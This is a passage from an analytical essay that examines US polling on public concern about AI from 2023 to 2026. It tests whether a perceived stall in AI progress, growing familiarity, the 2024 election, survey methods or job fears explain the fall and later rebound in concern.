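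Search data have the same weakness. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combines American Google searches for 20 AI-related terms into a monthly index. The terms cover technical concepts, applications, governance and generative AI, so the index can rise because more people want to use chatbots. The paper compares the index with Pew's question on how much people have heard about AI and reports a correlation of 0.57, but from only three points in time. Three random pairs of numbers would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 60% of the time.

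Searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" are more relevant. Google Trends shows them growing steadily in 2025, apart from a jump on 5 June that disappeared on 2 August. Public interest rarely starts and stops on a particular day, so automated searches or a change in Google's counting may have caused the jump.

Pew's is still the best repeated measure, and it counts against the hypothesis, since the share of adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose by 7 points between 2023 and 2024. Even Weiss-Blatt, who thought the panic had collapsed by the end of 2024, wrote in Techdirt that AI-risk campaigners stepped up their messaging in the first part of that year, with hundreds of organizations involved. She is a critic with a reason to make the campaign look large, but her account doesn't suggest that the public stopped receiving warnings.

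### Whether people thought AI had slowed down

No pollster appears to have asked Americans in 2024 whether AI progress had stalled, so the central premise of the fatigue hypothesis has no direct measurement.

In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, about half of respondents said AI was moving too fast and almost nobody said it was too slow. In Pew's February 2026 poll, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). YouGov (2026) found that 71% answered "too fast" in early May and 65% did so three weeks later, in response to a slightly different question. In September the figure was 64%, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

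These polls leave a gap in 2024, but they wouldn't settle the question even without it, because people who think AI development has slowed may still think it is going too fast. A May 2025 poll reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) has the same problem. It found that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, but people can want that whether or not they think AI is currently advancing.

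A better question asks people to compare the pace of AI development with what they expected. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University's telephone poll from March of that year, found that 51% of adults said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. Quinnipiac did not ask this in its 2025 poll, so it can't show a trend. The nearest equivalent from the right period is a British poll by Public First, which found in the spring of 2024 that 54% thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, a much larger share than in 2023.

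Forecasts could also show whether people thought AI progress was slowing. In 2023, the median respondent to the Sentience Institute's survey expected artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-like abilities) within two years and superintelligence within five (Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli, 2024). If people had decided by late 2024 that progress was stalling, they should have predicted longer waits. The institute does not appear to have published comparable medians from that winter.

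YouGov asked the same question about machine intelligence in March 2024 and a year later. In 2024, 14% of respondents said AI was already more intelligent than people, and another 44% thought it likely to become so. The combined share was 2 points higher in 2025. If people had come to believe that AI progress had stalled, that share should have fallen, though someone could think progress had paused and still expect AI to overtake people eventually.

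### Most of the fall came too early

Bloomberg's report that leading companies were getting disappointing gains from larger models came out in November 2024. By then, most of the measured falls had already happened:

| Change | Points | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, AI does more harm than good | −9 | Complete by 6 May 2024 |
| YouGov, concerned about extinction | −7 | Between April 2023 and mid-March 2024 |
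| YouGov, concerned about extinction | −3 | Between mid-March and early December 2024 |
| YouGov, AI will have negative effects on society | −8 | Between mid-March and early December 2024 |

Gallup's figure was the same in May 2025 as in May 2024, so there is no sign of a second fall after the reports appeared. The figure could have dipped and recovered between the two polls, but the dip would have had to disappear within six months.

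The detailed answers to the extinction question also suggest that the change came early. The share of YouGov's respondents who were "not at all concerned" rose from 17% in April 2023 to 23% on 20 November, more than twice the increase that chance would easily produce. The share who were "very concerned" hardly changed, going from 19% to 18%. The clearest move towards dismissing the danger outright therefore came in 2023, a year before the plateau stories. A lack of AI news can hardly explain it either, since the November poll took place three days after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman.

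That means stalled progress could explain at most the last 3 points of the fall in concern about extinction, which are within the noise, and the improvement in people's expectations about society. The timing is possible, since YouGov began interviewing for its December wave about two weeks after the Bloomberg report. But most respondents would have had to hear about a technical dispute over larger models, or notice the slowdown themselves, and then decide within two weeks that AI would be better for society than they had thought.

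### The case for fatigue

The hypothesis looks stronger if it doesn't depend on the reports of November 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and for more than a year afterwards no new chatbot seemed as startling to the general public. Someone who read in spring 2023 that AI might soon escape human control could see, about a year later, that chatbots still made up court cases. Even without reading anything about diminishing returns, that person might conclude that the warnings had been exaggerated.

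This version fits the dates much better, and it also fits the differences between questions. Concern about extinction, which would require far more capable systems, fell by 10 points from April 2023 to December 2024. Worry about misuse, which was already possible with the systems of 2023, held steady in Ipsos' polls through January 2024, and workers' concern about their own jobs was flat until at least August. If the calm depended on a temporary lull, we would expect the figures to recover later, as YouGov's and Gallup's did.

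Some of the evidence is hard to reconcile even with this version. Gallup's respondents were just as likely to expect job losses after the fall in perceived harm as before it, but people who thought the technology had disappointed should have become less sure that jobs would be lost. Answers about machine intelligence also stayed stable, which is hard to explain for the same reason.

The hypothesis also predicts the largest fall among people who thought progress had stalled. No survey identifies them, but people who follow AI closely were the most likely to have read about disappointing models. In December 2024, 49% of those who told YouGov they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. This group was only 12% of the sample, or about 130 people, but the gap between them and the remaining respondents was about 15 points, and 12 would have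 been statistically significant. They may have been even more concerned a year earlier, so this doesn't rule out a fall among them, but it does show that the respondents who considered themselves best informed had not generally dismissed the danger.

Alarm could also have faded without anyone forming a view about progress. The pause letter and the extinction statement were frightening news, and fear caused by news often wears off when nothing further happens. Like fatigue, fading alarm would lower concern about extinction more than concern about jobs, because the 2023 headlines were about extinction. It would also begin soon after the headlines, as the fall in YouGov's polls did. The two explanations differ mainly in whether people who still expected rapid progress also became less alarmed. To tell them apart, a pollster would have had to ask the same people how fast they expected AI to progress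 and how concerned they were about it.

### Familiarity

Perhaps people calmed down because they started using AI. If so, users should have been less concerned than non-users, and concern should have fallen as use spread.

YouGov reported that the share of Americans who had ever used AI tools rose from 51% in March 2024 to 59% in December. Another YouGov poll that March found 44%, which would make the increase larger. From either starting point, the rise is larger than chance would easily produce, and it came while expectations about society were improving.

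New users can't account for much of Gallup's fall, however. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 23% in 2024. If those new users had started with the same views as everyone else, about 40% of them would have thought that AI did more harm than good. Even if all of that 40% had changed their minds, the national figure would have dropped by only 2 points. If familiarity explains the fall, it must have mostly changed the views of existing users, or of people who knew AI through colleagues, other products and the news.

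The comparison between people who know a lot about AI and people who know little is also less simple than it looks. Gallup found in 2024 that the more knowledgeable were generally less likely to express concern about AI's effects. But the 9% who called themselves extremely knowledgeable were just as likely as the whole public to see net harm:

| Gallup, spring 2024 | More harm than good | More good than harm |
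|---|---|---|
| Extremely knowledgeable | 31% | 22% |
| All adults | 31% | 13% |

The extremely knowledgeable stood out because more of them saw AI as a net good. Frequent users show the same pattern. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly told YouGov that its effects on society would be positive, and 27% said negative. The published totals imply that about 14% of everyone else said positive and 56% negative.

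The relationship is reversed for concern about extinction. In April 2023, frequent users of AI were much more concerned than people who never used it, and in December 2024 the self-described experts were more concerned than others. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were more likely than those who knew hardly anything to be very excited about it (12% against 3%) and to be very concerned (50% against 31%).

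Age probably explains some of the link between knowledge and concern. In March 2024, 20% of adults under 30 said they knew a great deal about AI, compared with 7% of older people, and young adults have also been more concerned about extinction. But if knowing more about AI reliably calmed people, the most knowledgeable should not have been among the most concerned. Familiarity is therefore a reasonable explanation for part of the fall Gallup found, since using a chatbot can show people its benefits, but it is a poor explanation for the fall in concern about extinction.

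The later data are harder to reconcile with the idea that familiarity with AI reduces concern. Gottfried and colleagues reported that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, although Pew had changed the question. Gallup found that the share who felt at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Over the same period, perceived harm rose by 8 points. Familiarity may reassure people at first and worry them later, but an explanation that allows for both effects can fit almost any poll.

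### The 2024 election

Americans often change their answers about the economy or the government when a different party wins the White House. If they did the same with AI after November 2024, Republicans should have become less concerned and Democrats more concerned.

Pew's questions about confidence show a change of exactly this kind. Gottfried and colleagues give the percentage who had little or no confidence in each institution:

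| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 |

A national total can hide opposing shifts within it. On companies, Republicans became more confident and Democrats less so by almost the same amount, so the total didn't change. The reversal on government was well under way soon after President Trump took office. In March 2025, according to Anderson and Bishop, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively.

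In Pew's surveys, concern about AI also fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats between 2023 and 2025, though concern need not depend on who runs the government the way confidence in a regulator does. The 2024 election may have caused part of that shift, but most of the Democratic increase since 2021 had come by 2023, under a Democratic president. Without the party figures for August 2024, nobody can say how much of the later change came after the election.

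The election can't explain the main falls, because Gallup had finished its 2024 interviews six months earlier and most of the drop in YouGov's extinction series had happened by March. It could help explain the unusually optimistic responses in the December wave, which began three weeks after the vote. If Republicans make up about 45% of adults, a 7-point drop in their concern about extinction would have lowered the national figure by 3 points. But Republicans' negative expectations about society would have had to fall by about 18 points, with Democrats' unchanged, to produce the whole 8-point national fall, and that is twice the 9-point fall that Pew measured among Republicans over two years.

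Partisanship matters more for the later polls. In April 2023, concern about extinction hardly differed between the parties. By March 2026, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned about AI. The parties differed mostly in how strongly they felt, since 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In another YouGov survey in 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race.

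But opposition to the president is unlikely to explain the whole rebound. Gallup found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, the largest drop of any political group, although they remained the most trusting. Similar majorities of Democrats (71%) and Republicans (66%) told YouGov in mid-2026 that AI was advancing too quickly.

### Samples and wording

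Some of the pattern may come from how the surveys were conducted. This is easiest to suspect in the extinction series, because YouGov switched from one-day polls to long questionnaires after the two 2023 waves.

YouGov's experiment on the pause letter shows that such a switch can affect results. On 3 April 2023, 69% of respondents to the short poll supported a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. Within about a week, YouGov asked a third of the people in its longer poll the same question, and 61% supported a pause. That 8-point drop is larger than the 6 or 7 points needed to rule out chance with about 330 people answering. The different format and the preceding questions are more likely causes than a fall in support as the letter became old news, because a week is a short time for opinion to change that much.

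The results from the winter of 2023–2024 are therefore especially suspect, because concern about extinction fell and "not sure" answers rose just as the format changed. Within the short polls, concern had fallen by only 3 points, about the smallest change they could detect. Within the long questionnaires of 2024, it also fell by 3 points, well within the noise.

Even with this objection, the polls show an overall fall in concern. YouGov's longer poll in April 2023 matched the short one on this question, so the format made no visible difference at that time. Between that poll and March 2024, concern fell by 7 points, more than the 5 or 6 needed to establish a change. The format mainly makes it less certain when the fall happened.

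YouGov's weights are a smaller worry. It weighted the March 2024 sample to be 33% Democratic and 31% Republican, and the December sample to be 31% Democratic and 32% Republican. Even if Democrats had been 20 points more concerned than Republicans, the change would have lowered the overall share who were concerned by less than half a point.

The surveys leave very different amounts of room for error:

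| Change | Points | How much samples and wording could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, more concerned than excited, 2023 to 2024 | −1 | All of it |
| Gallup, more harm than good, 2023 to 2024 | −9 | About 3 points, from chance |
| YouGov, extinction, April 2023 to December 2024 | −10 | About 4 points from chance, and perhaps more from the change of format |
| YouGov, negative effects on society, March to December 2024 | −8 | Nearly 6 points from chance |
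| Rethink Priorities, fair amount of worry or more, April 2023 to 2024 | +12 | About half, from the change of panel |

Differences in measurement are therefore a good explanation for part of the disagreement between the series, especially Rethink Priorities' rise. They don't explain Gallup's fall well, because Gallup used the same panel, the same question and nearly the same dates each time.

The answer options may explain more of the disagreement. If people's views softened only slightly in 2024, neither Gallup's 9-point change nor Pew's flat trend measures the shift very well.

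### What drove the rebound

If a lull in progress lowered concern, visible progress should have raised it again. YouGov's extinction figure turned upwards between March and June 2025, and Gallup's harm figure did so between May 2025 and the 2026 wave. The share of adults who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives also rose, from 44% in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to 55% in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll.

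The increase in Quinnipiac's polls is too large to be due to chance, but part of it came from people who had previously given no opinion. Among those who chose a side, the share expecting harm rose from 54% to 62%. In 2026, Quinnipiac also added questions about how excited and how concerned people were. These apparently came before the question about harm and may have made some respondents warier.

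Some evidence suggests that people noticed AI improving. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Gallup's respondents who thought AI was worse than people fell for several tasks, including by 5 points for medical advice. But most of the shift was to the view that AI was about as good as people, and the share who thought it better hardly changed. In mid-2026, YouGov found that 43% considered AI's reasoning worse than humans', 21% about the same and 17% better.

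Answers to other poll questions fit poorly with the idea that progress revived the fear. In YouGov's polls, belief in superhuman AI declined while concern about extinction was recovering. YouGov also found that the share of people with little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information rose from 43% to 50% in the spring of 2025, when that concern first recovered. People may have become more concerned because the technology was spreading quickly and still made mistakes, which is almost the opposite of being impressed by its new abilities.

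New warnings may have contributed. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which is sceptical of such warnings, describes a dramatic resurgence of claims about existential risk in 2025, and singles out *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The scenario came out in April, between the YouGov waves of March and June, but the book didn't appear until September, too late to explain the first part of the rebound. In mid-2026, YouGov asked Americans about the book's main claim, that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence, and 22% agreed while 50% disagreed. But a warning can make people more concerned even if they reject its conclusion.

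Jobs are a better explanation for 2026 than for 2025. The share of adults who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% between Quinnipiac's two polls. Among workers, the share concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%, after barely changing between 2023 and 2025. Gallup also found job fears and perceived harm rising together in 2026. The two were strongly linked in its 2024 survey, where 88% of those who saw net harm expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 59% of those who saw net good. The issue also crosses party lines. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans thought the government should prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

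But job fears had not risen when the rebound began. In June 2025, when concern about extinction recovered, workers were less pessimistic about employment in their own industries than they had been the previous August. Gallup's job figure was also slightly lower in May 2025 than a year earlier. Answers to YouGov's question about workers' own jobs had hardly changed even by April 2026, although its samples of workers are small enough to miss a rise like the one Quinnipiac found.

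Some of the newer complaints have nothing to do with how capable AI is. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 65% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community, and 72% of those opponents cited electricity costs as a reason. Nearly half of YouGov's respondents thought that building more data centres was bad for the country. A homeowner angry about her power bill may well say that AI does more harm than good without having any view on whether progress had stalled in 2024.

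Gallup's results by age also give mixed support for the fatigue hypothesis. Adults over 30 accounted for most of the fall in 2024, and by 2026 they had reversed about half of it, which is partly consistent with a temporary calm. Adults under 30 calmed down only slightly in 2024 and then became 17 points more negative than they had been in 2023. Recovery from fatigue could explain a return to their 2023 level, but not the rise beyond it.

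Growing exposure to AI might explain the pattern. Kennedy and colleagues found that the share of adults under 30 who had heard a lot about AI rose from about a third in 2022 to 62% in 2025, while among people aged 65 and over it rose by 13 points, to 32%. Young adults also had more reason to worry about starting a career. In Gallup's survey, the share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% between 2025 and 2026, and the share who expected it to create more fell from 14% to 5%. Politics may also contribute, since young adults lean Democratic. Gallup's published results don't show whether the young people who began to expect job losses were the same ones who began to think AI does more harm than good.
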